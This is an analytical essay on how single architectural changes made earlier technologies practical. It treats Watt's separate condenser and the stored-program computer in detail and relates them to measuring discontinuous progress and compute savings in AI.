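# Single Architectural Changes That Made Impractical Systems Practical, and What They Imply for AI

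## What an architectural change is and how the size of a jump is measured

An architectural change alters how a system's parts fit and work together, rather than improving a single part. James Watt made one in 1765, when he moved the condensing of steam from the engine's cylinder to a separate vessel, so that the same amount of coal did far more work. The builders of the first stored-program computers made another in the late 1940s by keeping a machine's instructions in the same memory as its data. Turbo codes, a 1993 method of protecting signals from noise, use two simple decoders that pass their estimates back and forth. The Transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, is the basis of most language models today.

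Each of these fields already had a working design, but a shortage of one resource kept it from wider use. Early steam engines burned too much coal, early electronic computers needed too many valves (the glass tubes that did the switching), radio links needed too much signal power, and language models needed too much computation. The scarce resource is the binding constraint. Relaxing it can make a technology practical, while improving other parts of the design helps little.

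This history interests people who plan for artificial intelligence because they disagree about whether AI will improve steadily or in leaps. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that works on the future of AI, studied past technologies at length in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). They argue that a leap to advanced AI is more likely than steady progress to come sooner than forecast, surprise people and shift a great deal of power.

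### Parts and the links between them

*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990), a study of companies that made the machines for aligning patterns on computer chips, gives the standard definition. It defines a component as a physically distinct part that does a well-defined job and embodies a "core design concept", meaning a choice of principle. In a room fan, using an electric motor to turn the blade is a core concept, and the particular motor is a component. The architecture is the plan by which the blade, motor, guard, controls and housing work together to move air. An architectural innovation changes the links between components and leaves the core concepts alone.

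An innovation can change the concepts, the links, both or neither, which gives four kinds:

| Kind | Core concepts | Links between parts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | Same | Same | A better blade for a ceiling fan |
| Modular | New | Same | Digital dialling in place of analogue dialling in a telephone |
| Architectural | Same | New | A portable fan, for a maker of ceiling fans |
| Radical | New | New | Central air conditioning |

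The portable fan has much the same blade, motor and controls as the ceiling fan. But its motor sits in the room next to the blade, inside a smaller body, so the designer has to rethink how motor size, blade dimensions, airflow and housing weight affect one another.

Henderson and Clark warned that these categories differ by degree, and that a change in one component often leads to a rearrangement of the others. Watt's condenser, for example, was both a new part and a new arrangement, so someone applying the definition strictly could classify it differently. A practical test is whether an engineer could have achieved the same gain by swapping one part for a better one of the same kind and leaving everything else alone. If so, the change was not architectural.

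The definition does not require a large gain in performance. Henderson and Clark wanted to explain why strong companies struggle with changes that look modest. In the mid-1970s Xerox faced rivals with smaller, more reliable copiers that required little new science. Although Xerox had invented the core technologies, it took almost eight years to bring out a competitive machine and lost half its market share in that time. This happens partly because once an industry settles on a dominant design, firms compete on better components and stop investing in knowledge of other arrangements. New arrangements probably also become harder to foresee, since the people who know the components best have had the least practice imagining them rearranged.

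### How a neural network learns

A neural network passes data through layers of simple units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron affects the next. Training is the search for good weights. The network makes a guess, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This repeats over an enormous number of examples. A language model typically learns by guessing the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a text. The loss measures how badly it guesses, so lower is better. Some loss always remains, because nobody can predict every word a stranger will write. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts this minimum at 1.9 for the web text in its experiments.

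Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Researchers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication, and estimate the total for a training run with a rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A model with one billion weights that reads 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The rule also applies to networks that process data other than text, such as the particle-physics models in *Predict before you train* (2026). At the top of the range, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly four million times as much as the one-billion-weight model.

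Pre-training on a huge body of data gives an AI model its general knowledge, and post-training then refines its behaviour or its skill at particular tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent improvement to post-training and to extra compute when the model is used.

Two of the best-known advances in AI, backpropagation and reasoning training, are training methods, not architectures. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, so that training can correct all the weights at once. Reasoning training teaches a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Neither changes how the network's parts are connected, so both fall outside the definition on a strict reading of Henderson and Clark.

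They still belong beside the architectural cases. A working AI system includes the data, the training procedure and the computation used for each answer as well as the network, and both methods changed how those parts work together. Researchers who measure AI progress also look beyond the network. Gundlach and colleagues use the word "algorithm" for both new network designs and new training recipes. A writer for Epoch AI counts both the switch to the Transformer and the first reasoning models as software progress, meaning that better algorithms or data reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. A strict count of architectural jumps would still leave out both training methods.

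### Size in years of earlier progress

One measure of a jump is how early it came. A discontinuity is progress that arrives well ahead of the earlier trend, and AI Impacts expresses it in years of progress at the previous rate. In its worked example, the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years at the old rate, only five years have passed, and the discontinuity is therefore 95 years. As a formula:

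discontinuity = (new record − old record) ÷ yearly rate − years since the old record

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It adds the label "robust" when a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from a well-formed trend. Because the formula subtracts the time that has passed, a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's expected progress in a day has a discontinuity of zero.

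The size of a discontinuity also depends on the trend line. Suppose the record in the example had been growing exponentially, by a third of one per cent a year, which is still two units a year at 600. Growth from 600 to 800 would then take about 86 years, and the discontinuity would shrink from 95 years to 81. The difference can be much larger in real cases. The *Great Eastern*, Isambard Kingdom Brunel's giant steamship of 1858, was around 400 years ahead of the trend in Royal Navy warships if that trend was exponential, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if it was hyperbolic, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date.

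Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*, an independent check on some of this work, ran into the same problem. The first cosmonaut's flight was only one year off the prediction of one fitted curve, but that curve would eventually have predicted negative travel times. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* assumes linear or exponential progress unless the data very clearly have another shape. Within that rule, researchers use their judgement to choose a curve.

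The size of a jump also depends on the metric. A new cotton gin, a machine that strips the seeds from cotton, might change how much cotton one worker cleans in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, or the number of injured workers. A large change in one of these can come with a small change in another, so saying that a technology "jumped" is incomplete without naming the metric.

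### Size as a saving of the scarce resource

The other yardstick is the factor by which a change relaxes the binding constraint, for example how many times less coal an engine burns for the same work. In AI the scarce resource is compute, and the factor is the compute-equivalent gain: how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gave a recipe for it:

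1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C, and measure its performance.
2. Do the same with the new technique, at the same C.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach the better score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the old method would need five times the compute to match the new one, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues devised this measure for techniques added after the initial training, such as teaching a model to use a calculator. Other researchers have since applied it to network designs and training methods.

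The figure is specific to a task. One technique in the survey by Davidson and colleagues trains a model on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences. Its gain was above 3,900 at following instructions, above 130 on some other language tests, and zero on many others. The estimates are rough because they are based on other people's published results. They also cover only training compute, and some of the techniques use a hundred or more times as much compute to produce each answer.

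The gain can also change as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function, f(C): the new method needs only C ÷ f(C) to match what the old one achieves with C. In their experiments the loss above the floor falls roughly as a power of compute:

loss − floor = A × C^(−α)

If the old and new methods share the same exponent α, the gain is the same factor at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, setting the two losses equal shows that the gain f(C) grows in proportion to C^(1 − α_old/α_new). For example, if the old exponent is 0.05 and the new one is 0.10, the gain grows as the square root of compute, so using 100 times more compute makes the gain 10 times larger. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the earlier network that read text one word at a time, appears to be scale-dependent in this way. If the old method stops improving, the gain is undefined because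 no amount of compute would close the gap.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which old method is used for comparison. They take a series of ever larger models that all share one improved design. The gain of these models over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two. Anyone who reports a rate of algorithmic progress therefore has to name the old method.

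The two measures can give opposite impressions of the same change. A tenfold saving in a field that had been improving by 1% a year is worth about 231 years of progress. In AI, the Epoch AI writer's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with a likely range from twofold to fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, the same saving is worth one year. To reach the ten-year threshold, a new method would have to cut compute by a factor of about ten billion, or about a thousand at the slow end of the range. In a fast-moving field, a large saving can therefore be hard to distinguish from the trend, partly because earlier jumps helped make the trend so steep.

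### What people could have predicted

To foresee a jump, someone has to predict whether it is possible, how large it will be, and when it will come. People often get one of these right and miss the others. Henderson and Clark recount that in the mid-1950s, RCA's engineers built a prototype of a portable transistor radio using technology in which the company excelled. RCA knew that such a radio was possible, but it thought the product inferior and saw little reason to pursue it. Sony entered the American market with small radios that it made under licence from RCA.

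The intercontinental missile, though not an architectural change, shows that the size of a jump can be known in advance. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so the distance it has to cover largely fixes its speed. Any such missile that crossed the Atlantic had to travel at thousands of knots, while the fastest earlier crossing in AI Impacts' record of military payloads was at 288 knots. The rough size of the jump could therefore be calculated before the Soviet R-7 flew in 1957, but its date depended on how quickly rocket engineers could extend the range.

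The size of a scale-dependent gain in AI is hard to measure. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such a method may look modest in a small experiment, and that some methods might even do worse at small scale and help only in a large training run. Researchers would then have to do the large run before they knew how much the method would help.

Dates also need care, because an invention has several. Lead time is the number of years between the idea, the first working demonstration and wide use. The first transatlantic telegraph cable carried messages in 1858 but failed after about a month, and the next working cable came in 1866. A forecast of 1860 would have been two years off for the demonstration and six years off for lasting service. AI Impacts measures jumps by the best performance on record, so a jump can appear in its data well before the invention has much practical effect.

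The cases above are ones that people remember, and people remember Watt's engine because it worked. AI Impacts built its collection from around ninety suggestions, some submitted for a cash bounty on examples of sudden progress and some found by searching for abrupt-looking graphs. It describes the result as heavily skewed towards large jumps. It found a clear jump of a century or more in 12 of the 38 trends it examined, a share that is at best a loose upper bound for technology in general. The bias is probably worse for single rearrangements, because a failed design seldom leaves a series of records. To estimate how often such changes succeed, a forecaster would also need to count the proposals that looked just as promising beforehand but failed.

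## Watt's separate condenser, 1765 to 1800

The improvement James Watt's engine made is easier to measure than that of most inventions, because mine owners paid for the engine according to the coal it saved, and both sides recorded the savings. It competed with the engine that Thomas Newcomen, a Devon ironmonger, developed in the early 1710s to pump water out of mines. Newcomen's engine was sturdy and reliable, but it burned a lot of coal.

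### Where the heat went

A Newcomen engine has an upright cylinder, open at the top, with a piston inside it. The piston hangs from one end of a heavy rocking beam, and the rod of the mine pump hangs from the other. Each stroke has four steps:

1. A valve opens and steam from the boiler fills the cylinder, while the weight of the pump rod pulls its end of the beam down and the piston up.
2. The valve closes and a jet of cold water sprays into the cylinder. The steam turns back into water, which takes up far less room, and leaves a partial vacuum.
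3. The air outside pushes the piston down into the vacuum. The beam tips, and the pump rod rises and lifts the water.
4. The valve opens for the next stroke, but the spray has cooled the cylinder. The first steam to enter condenses on the cold metal and does no work until the walls are hot again.

The engine wastes its coal in step 4, because the boiler has to reheat the same mass of metal at every stroke.

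Watt made scientific instruments for Glasgow College. In 1763 a professor asked him to repair a model Newcomen engine that stopped after a few strokes. According to *James Watt, Instrument Maker*, an online history of the invention, the walls of its two-inch cylinder were about five times as thick as they would have been in a true scale model. The model therefore had far more metal to reheat for its size than a real engine, and Watt found that each stroke used several times the cylinder's volume of steam.

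Watt tried spraying in less cold water, after working out how much the steam needed. Steam gives up a lot of heat when it condenses, and in one of his experiments it heated about six times its own weight of water to boiling point. Joseph Black, a professor at the college, was measuring the same effect and called it latent heat, the heat that a substance takes in or gives out when it changes state at a constant temperature. But when Watt used just enough water to condense the steam and leave the walls hot, the engine had hardly any power. Water boils at a lower temperature in a partial vacuum, so some of the condensed water boiled off again in the hot cylinder and spoiled the vacuum. As long as the steam condensed inside the cylinder, an engine could not have both a strong vacuum and a hot cylinder. A better nozzle or a thinner wall could reduce the loss but not remove this conflict.

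In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a second vessel. He connected the cylinder by a pipe and a valve to this condenser, which stayed cold and empty of air. When the valve opened, steam rushed from the cylinder into the condenser and turned to water. The vacuum extended back through the pipe, and the piston came down without cold water touching the cylinder.

The separate condenser made other changes possible. Watt closed the top of the cylinder, used steam instead of air to push the piston down, and surrounded the cylinder with a jacket of steam to keep it hot. He also needed a pump to remove water and leaked air from the condenser. The coal savings that mines recorded came from all these changes, so they probably overstate the condenser's own effect. In 1778 Watt refused a request to let other engineers fit condensers to ordinary engines. He wrote that he had tried this and that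 the savings would not have been great compared with those of the complete machine. He also admitted a commercial motive, since such conversions would have cut the profits of his partnership with Matthew Boulton, a Birmingham manufacturer.

### Duty, and Smeaton's 130 tests

Engineers compared pumping engines by their duty, the work that an engine did with a fixed amount of coal:

duty = (pounds of water × feet raised) ÷ bushels of coal

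Davies Gilbert, in *On the Progressive Improvements Made in the Efficiency of Steam Engines* (1830), calculated the duty of two Newcomen engines at Poldice, a Cornish mine, from measurements that Boulton, Watt and the mine's representatives made jointly in 1778. Over 61 days, the engines burned 14,080 bushels of coal, which Gilbert took as 84 pounds each, and the pumps moved a column of water weighing 34,185 pounds by 33 feet a minute. That gives a duty of about 7.04 million foot-pounds per bushel. In *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844), William Pole judged this slightly above the average for the county.

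John Smeaton, the leading civil engineer of the day, was Watt's main rival in improving the engine. In 1769 he computed the performance of fifteen engines around Newcastle. By Pole's figures their duty averaged 5.59 million and ranged from 3.22 million to 7.44 million. Smeaton then built an experimental engine at his home near Leeds. *Smeaton vs Watt* (Masterton, 2024) recounts that he ran 130 tests on it, changing one factor at a time. He tried different loads on the piston, valve timings, injection nozzles and kinds of coal. He also insulated the piston and used the warm waste water to feed the boiler.

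Smeaton's engine for Long Benton colliery, designed in 1772, had a duty of 9.45 million. Masterton calls it 25% more efficient than any earlier engine, which is consistent with a comparison to the best of the Newcastle engines. It was 69% more efficient than their average, and Grace's Guide, a reference site on British industry, gives the engine it replaced a duty of only 4.6 million. Pole could not identify any new part that Smeaton had added. Smeaton had improved the proportions of a design that had barely changed since about 1720. Other engineers had spent those fifty years altering the boiler, with little success.

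### How much better Watt's engine was

In 1793 seventeen Watt engines in Cornwall had an average duty of 19.57 million. Nobody certified this figure as the committee had certified the Poldice one, though Gilbert saw no reason to doubt it. How large an improvement it represents depends on the older engine:

| Older engine | Duty (millions) | Watt's 1793 average is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
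| Average of fifteen Newcastle engines, 1769 | 5.59 | 3.5 |
| Two engines at Poldice, 1778 | 7.04 | 2.8 |
| Best of the Newcastle engines, 1769 | 7.44 | 2.6 |
| Smeaton's Long Benton engine, 1772 | 9.45 | 2.1 |

Smeaton's result matches the last row. In about 1778 he tested two of Watt's engines and found duties of about 18 and 18.5 million. Pole reports that he concluded they did double the work of his own. Masterton puts Watt's engine at three times Smeaton's, which would require a duty of about 28 million. Only the best engine of Watt's time approached that. The "three times" probably comes from comparisons with ordinary Newcomen engines, such as a 1779 newspaper claim that mines could save two thirds of their fuel. Boulton and Watt had a reason to prefer that comparison, since their fee rose with the saving, and Watt told Smeaton that "our own interest makes us except your improved engines".

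The duty of Watt's engines also varied. In a 1798 list of twenty-one, leaving out two doubtful returns, it ranged from 6.1 to 27.5 million and averaged only 15.78 million. Many people in Cornwall thought that the engines had deteriorated after Watt moved away. In *British engineering skills in the age of steam* (2017), Harry Kitsikopoulos compared 111 records of fuel use with contemporary tables of ideal performance. He found no steady improvement in how well engineers ran either type of engine during its first 25 years.

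The number of years of earlier progress the jump represents depends on the period used for comparison. Duty barely rose in the half-century before Smeaton, so at that pace the jump would have taken an almost unlimited number of years. Under Smeaton, the best duty rose from 7.44 million in 1769 to 9.45 million at Long Benton in 1772, and at that rate the 18.5 million of 1778 was only seven or eight years early. If Long Benton counts from February 1774, when Grace's Guide says it started work, the jump was about 18 years early. Smeaton could hardly have kept up either pace for long, because adjusting the proportions of a fixed design eventually stops producing gains.

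### A Cornish coal bill

Cornwall had no coal of its own, and ships brought it from Wales. *Engine Dues*, an appendix to a thesis on Cornish engines, gives a price of about £1 a ton at the mine in 1760. At the rate measured in 1778, the two Poldice engines would have burned about 3,160 tons in a year. The table shows the bill for the same pumping with each kind of engine, using Long Benton's duty for Smeaton's design and the 1793 average for Watt's:

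| Engine | Coal a year | Fee to Boulton and Watt | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing Newcomen engines | £3,160 | none | £3,160 |
| Smeaton's improved design | £2,350 | none | £2,350 |
| Watt's engine | £1,140 | £670 | £1,810 |

The fee is one third of the saving over the old engines. This is close to what the Wheal Busy mine paid under an actual contract, which was £700 a year out of an estimated saving of £2,400.

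A mine with old engines could therefore cut its annual bill by 43%, but a mine that already had one of Smeaton's would have saved only 23%. In 1779 Smeaton wrote an anonymous letter to a newspaper arguing that the royalty would make Watt's engine the more expensive one. He was wrong about Cornwall, but he had more of a case at a colliery, where coal was a quarter of the Cornish price. There, the same Watt engine would have saved about £340 a year over the old ones and £135 over Smeaton's. One of Boulton and Watt's first engines, for a colliery near Birmingham, cost £2,000.

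### Eleven years from idea to sale

Watt had the idea in 1765, patented it in 1769 and sold engines from 1776. Money caused part of the delay. His business partner had died, and in 1768 John Roebuck, an ironmaster whose coal mine kept flooding, took on Watt's debts in return for two thirds of the invention. Watt built a full-sized prototype at Kinneil in Scotland, but he also had to earn a living as a canal engineer. Roebuck went bankrupt in 1773. Boulton, one of his creditors, took over his share, and Watt moved to Birmingham the next year.

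The harder problem was the piston. Newcomen had sealed his with a layer of water on top, which would have boiled away in a cylinder that stayed hot. Watt tried pistons of leather, cork and asbestos, and sealants that included horse dung and tallow, but steam still leaked past because nobody could bore a large cylinder accurately enough. The blade followed any unevenness in the casting, and its weight made it cut more from the bottom than from the top. In 1775 the ironmaster John Wilkinson mounted the cutter on a rigid bar supported at both ends. His cylinders were accurate to about a tenth of an inch, which was enough for Watt's piston.

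Some of the wait may have been Watt's choice. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* cites a 1965 study of the venture in which F. M. Scherer argued that Newcomen's seal could probably have worked in Watt's design. That engine would have been less efficient than the final version but better than Newcomen's, and a less exacting inventor might have sold it earlier.

Customers also had to trust a complicated machine from a new firm. Boulton and Watt asked for a third of the value of the coal saved, and a locked counter on the engine recorded its strokes. Pole adds that in the early years they took old engines in part payment, gave credit, and sometimes put up an engine at their own expense. The fee was awkward to calculate because it depended on how much coal a Newcomen engine would have burned doing the same work. Cornish owners never fully accepted the method, and the partners later moved to fixed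 annual charges. Still, they had sold forty engines by 1780, half of them to Cornish mines.

### Steam was already practical near coal

Newcomen engines were a success long before Watt. *The early diffusion of the steam engine in Britain, 1700–1800* (Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann, 2011) uses a list of all the engines known to have been built in Britain that century. Builders put up 97 Newcomen engines by 1733 and another 442 by 1774. Between 1775 and 1800, they put up 616 more, against 479 of Watt's (another historian, working from the papers of Watt's firm, counts 449). The yearly rate of Newcomen building roughly doubled after Watt's engine went on sale. The list records construction rather than use, and it may count an engine twice if the owner moved it, but these limitations are unlikely to reverse the results.

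Coal prices explain much of the pattern. Over the whole century, Northumberland, on the north-eastern coalfield, acquired 163 Newcomen engines and only 20 of Watt's. London, far from the mines, acquired 44 Newcomen engines and 77 of Watt's. Nuvolari and colleagues compared counties and estimated that each extra shilling on the price of coal meant 0.7 fewer Newcomen engines in a county between 1775 and 1800, but they found no significant effect for Watt's engines. When they instead divided counties into those with cheap and expensive coal, expensive coal was associated with 6.2 fewer Newcomen engines and 3.6 fewer of Watt's. Watt's engine depended less on cheap coal, but buyers still took the price into account.

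Watt's engines also spread faster within a county. They took 18 years on average to go from 10% to 90% of their estimated final number, against 68 years for Newcomen's. Efficiency was one reason, but Boulton and Watt also sold to the whole country and gave customers printed instructions, while local millwrights usually built Newcomen engines.

The claim that Watt's condenser made an impractical engine practical is too strong for Britain as a whole. It comes closest to the truth in Cornwall, though mines there had used Newcomen engines since the 1720s. But a large Newcomen engine burned about £3,000 of coal a year, which Pole says often cancelled out a mine's profits, and Boulton heard in the mid-1770s that only eighteen of the county's forty engines were at work. By 1780 Watt's engine had almost entirely replaced Newcomen's there. Factories needed further inventions, including Watt's double-acting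 engine of 1782, in which steam pushed the piston both ways, giving a smoother motion. Nuvolari and colleagues note that steam contributed only modestly to Britain's productivity growth until at least the 1830s, more than sixty years after Watt's idea.

### Who saw it coming

Anyone who knew what Watt knew could see early that a large gain was possible. The engine used several cylinders' worth of steam to fill one, although the thick-walled model exaggerated the waste. Boulton also saw the commercial potential, and in 1769, with no working engine to sell, he wrote to Watt about a factory that would "serve all the world with engines of all sizes".

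Smeaton knew of the patent and discussed its principles with Watt in 1770, but he went on testing the old design. According to Samuel Smiles's *Lives of Boulton and Watt* (1865), Boulton found London engineers in 1776 repeating the view of Smeaton's Society of Engineers that neither the tools nor the workmen existed to make such a machine precisely enough. That objection had been fair until Wilkinson's boring machine appeared in 1775. Smeaton inspected a Watt engine near London in 1777 and thought it too complex. After his own tests showed double the duty, he asked to use the condenser on his engines, and by about 1783 he had fully conceded.

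Watt underestimated how much the engine could still improve. When he examined the best engine of his time, at Herland Manor mine, it had a duty of about 27 million. He pronounced it perfect and reportedly said no further improvement was possible. By December 1829 the best engine in Cornwall had reached 75.6 million, and the average was about 41.5 million, twice that of 1793. Gilbert wrote that the engine's principles had not changed. He credited the gains to higher-pressure steam, which engineers let expand through most of the stroke, and to better boilers, better insulation and larger engines.

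## The stored-program computer, 1945 to 1951

ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, was the fastest calculating machine in the world when it began work at the end of 1945. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly designed it at the University of Pennsylvania for the US Army. It could do 5,000 additions a second, but it could store only 200 decimal digits of changing data, and each new problem took days to set up. Before ENIAC solved its first problem, its designers and the mathematician John von Neumann were planning a successor, EDVAC, to overcome both difficulties.

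### Setting up a problem on ENIAC

ENIAC consisted of several dozen units. Twenty were accumulators, each of which stored a ten-digit number and could add another number to it. Other units multiplied, divided, or read and punched cards. When one unit finished its job, it sent a pulse down a cable to the next. The pulse only started that unit, and the switches an operator had set on its panel determined what it did. To run a different problem, people had to move the cables and reset the switches. *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) quotes a member of the Army's ENIAC team who compared this to designing a special-purpose computer out of ENIAC's parts for each job.

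The number of switches also limited what a problem could contain. The multiplier had 24 sets of controls, and each set could call for one multiplication. Any choice that depended on an earlier result took one of ten counters in a unit called the master programmer and an output socket on an accumulator. A problem could use up one kind of control while others remained unused.

Each problem on ENIAC required thousands of wires, which took several days to plug in and many more to check, according to a first-hand account on Columbia University's computing history site. The operators then ran the problem for as long as they had data, and typically changed over only once every few weeks. The Computer History Museum's *ENIAC being set up* also gives the setup time as "many days", including designing the configuration.

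ENIAC was also short of storage. It had almost 18,000 valves, and about 11,000 of them were in the accumulators, according to Haigh, Priestley and Rope's *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (2014). That is 55 valves for each of the 200 digits they held, though some of those valves did the adding. *Universal High-Speed Digital Computers* (1950), by Williams, Kilburn and Tootill, gives a figure for storage alone of ten double valves per digit, each with two valves in one glass tube. ENIAC also had three "function tables", banks of knobs that held about 4,000 digits, which the machine could read but not change.

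### The 1945 design

Von Neumann described the new machine in *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, dated June 1945. It carries only his name, and people have argued ever since about how much credit Eckert and Mauchly deserve. The design had one memory, one arithmetic unit and one control unit. The memory was to hold 8,192 words of 32 bits each in numbered locations, and a word could be either a number or an instruction. The control unit would fetch an instruction, have the rest of the machine carry it out, and go on to the next location unless the instruction was a jump to another location.

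Suppose that location 20 holds the number 36, location 21 holds 14, and a program to add them is in locations 1 to 3:

| Location | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy the number in location 20 to the arithmetic unit | The arithmetic unit holds 36 |
| 2 | Copy the number in location 21 to the arithmetic unit | The arithmetic unit holds 36 and 14 |
| 3 | Add the two numbers and put the sum in location 22 | Location 22 holds 50 |

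The control unit reads location 1 and carries out the copy, then reads and carries out the instructions in locations 2 and 3, and moves on to location 4. To add different numbers, an operator changes the contents of locations 20 and 21. To do a different calculation, the operator puts different instructions in memory, without moving any cables.

Since an instruction is stored as digits, a program can do arithmetic on it. A short program can add up a thousand numbers by repeating itself and increasing the memory address in its fetch instruction by one each time, instead of using a thousand separate fetch instructions. Von Neumann let programs change only the address in an instruction. One bit in every word marked the word as an instruction or a number, and this protected the rest of the instruction.

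The plan depended on a cheaper memory, the mercury delay line that Eckert had recently invented. This was a tube of mercury with a crystal at each end. The first crystal turned electrical pulses into sound, which travelled slowly through the mercury. The second turned the sound back into pulses, and a circuit cleaned them up and sent them round again. The tube could hold hundreds of bits at once, all sharing the same few valves. However, the machine had to wait for the word it wanted to reach the end of the tube. Storing consecutive instructions one after another in the tube shortened the wait.

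### How large the jump was

Delay-line memory needed far fewer valves per digit than ENIAC's accumulators. EDSAC, which Maurice Wilkes's group built at Cambridge University along EDVAC lines, held 8,704 bits in its delay lines, equivalent to about 2,700 decimal digits, and had around 3,000 valves in total. Even if all of them are counted as memory, that is 1.1 valves per digit, against 55 in ENIAC's accumulators, a saving of about fiftyfold. ENIAC used ten double valves per digit for storage alone, and compared with those the saving was at least ninefold. Both figures are underestimates, because many of EDSAC's valves were used for arithmetic and control.

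The memory that von Neumann wanted was impractical to build from valves. Storing its 262,000 bits the way ENIAC did would have taken about 820,000 double valves, partly because ENIAC used ten of them for each decimal digit, which needs only three or four bits. Even with one double valve per bit, the memory would have needed 262,000 of them, and valves were bulky, unreliable and a fire risk.

The time needed to change problems fell even further. EDSAC read its programs from paper tape at six or seven characters a second. At about five characters an instruction, a program that filled its 512-instruction memory would have loaded in under seven minutes, while ENIAC's operators had needed days to change problems. People still had to write and debug each program, but the machine no longer sat idle while they wrote it.

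Expressing either gain in years of earlier progress makes little sense, because ENIAC had almost no electronic predecessors from which to draw a trend line.

### From the report to working machines

In the summer of 1946 the University of Pennsylvania ran a course on building stored-program computers. ENIAC was in the same building, but the organisers, who included its designers, had not originally planned to show it to the students because they thought its approach was already out of date.

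Building the replacement took longer, and the first machine to run a program in the new style was ENIAC itself. In early 1947 von Neumann wanted to simulate nuclear chain reactions for the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, but the computer his own group was building in Princeton was years from completion. Richard Clippinger, a mathematician at the Army laboratory that now housed ENIAC, wrote in *A Logical Coding System Applied to the ENIAC* (1948) that von Neumann proposed running the machine "in a way very different" from the one its designers had intended.

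The plan was to wire ENIAC permanently so that its units would carry out a standard list of instructions, each with a two-digit code. A program would be a row of these codes set on the knobs of the function tables. Adele Goldstine, who had written the manual for the original ENIAC, drafted the first full plan in July 1947. The physicist Nick Metropolis began installing a later version on 29 March 1948, and it passed its first proper demonstration on 12 April. The nuclear simulation kept breaking down until Metropolis slowed the machine's clock from 100 to 60 kilohertz, and it finished on 10 May.

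The Manchester Baby followed on 21 June, when it ran a 17-line program, according to the Computer History Museum's *Programming the ENIAC*. Williams and colleagues built it mainly to test a way of storing bits as spots of charge on a cathode-ray tube, and they wrote that it could handle only "quite trivial computations". It had no circuit for addition, so adding two numbers took five instructions that subtracted and changed signs. Its parts soon went into a full-sized computer, the Manchester Mark 1.

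EDSAC ran its first programs on 6 May 1949. It was the first computer capable of substantial work that had been designed from the start to run stored programs, and it had regular users by early 1950. Eckert and Mauchly had left the university by then, and EDVAC did not operate until 1952. The first working demonstration, on a converted machine, came nearly three years after von Neumann's report, and regular use of a new machine came between four and five years after it.

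| Machine | First ran | Writable memory (bits) | Longest program (instructions) | One addition (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDVAC, as planned in 1945 | | 262,000 | 8,192 | |
| ENIAC, as built | December 1945 | 640 | Depended on cables and switches | 200 |
| ENIAC, converted | April 1948 | 640 | About 1,460 | 1,200 |
| Manchester Baby | June 1948 | 1,024 | 32 | 2,880 |
| EDSAC | May 1949 | 8,704 | 512 | 1,500 |

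The program lengths are upper limits, because the same memory also held numbers. No machine built by 1949 had nearly as much memory as the 1945 plan proposed.

### What ENIAC lost and gained

Conversion made ENIAC six times slower at a single addition, and ten times slower at the reduced clock speed that the simulation needed. The slowdown was greater for some problems, because the converted machine could no longer do several additions at once. It also had less room for data, because several accumulators now handled control and arithmetic. That left 131 digits that a programmer could use without special care.

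In return, users could run long programs and check them more easily. The simulation had about 840 instructions, including a subroutine (a section of code that other parts of the program can call), and Haigh and colleagues doubt that EDSAC could have run it usefully. Operators could read the whole program off the knobs, correct an instruction by turning one, and step through a calculation one operation at a time. Clippinger hoped that his report would make coding straightforward for physicists and aerodynamicists, according to an abstract in *ENIAC short code*, an entry in HOPL, an online history of programming languages. Speed mattered less than it might seem, because reading or punching one card took 0.6 seconds, enough time for 500 additions.

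The nuclear simulation was the thirteenth problem on an early list of ENIAC's work. From then until August 1952 the machine ran around 75 problems in the new style. The comparison overstates the benefit of the conversion, because the Army had spent much of the earlier period moving the machine from Philadelphia to Maryland and getting it working again. Better evidence of the benefit comes from February 1949, when the staff received an order to temporarily restore the old wiring so that ENIAC could run its original ballistics programs. Von Neumann protested that changing over twice would probably take far longer than anyone expected, and the staff ignored the order.

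### One change or several

Haigh and colleagues think the term "stored-program concept" causes confusion. Histories of computing usually treat it as a single idea that separates modern computers from older ones, but people in the 1940s spoke of "EDVAC-type" machines, by which they meant a whole package of ideas. Haigh and colleagues could not find the phrase "stored program" in any publication of that decade. The earliest use they found was in 1949, within an IBM team that needed to distinguish a program in electronic memory from one wired on a plugboard.

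Haigh and colleagues divide the package into three parts:

- **The modern code paradigm** is a way of writing programs, as a sequence of simple coded instructions in numbered locations, with jumps and changeable addresses.
- **The von Neumann architecture** is the division into memory, control and arithmetic units, with one operation at a time.
- **The EDVAC hardware paradigm** is a large, cheap electronic memory with binary numbers and as few valves as possible.

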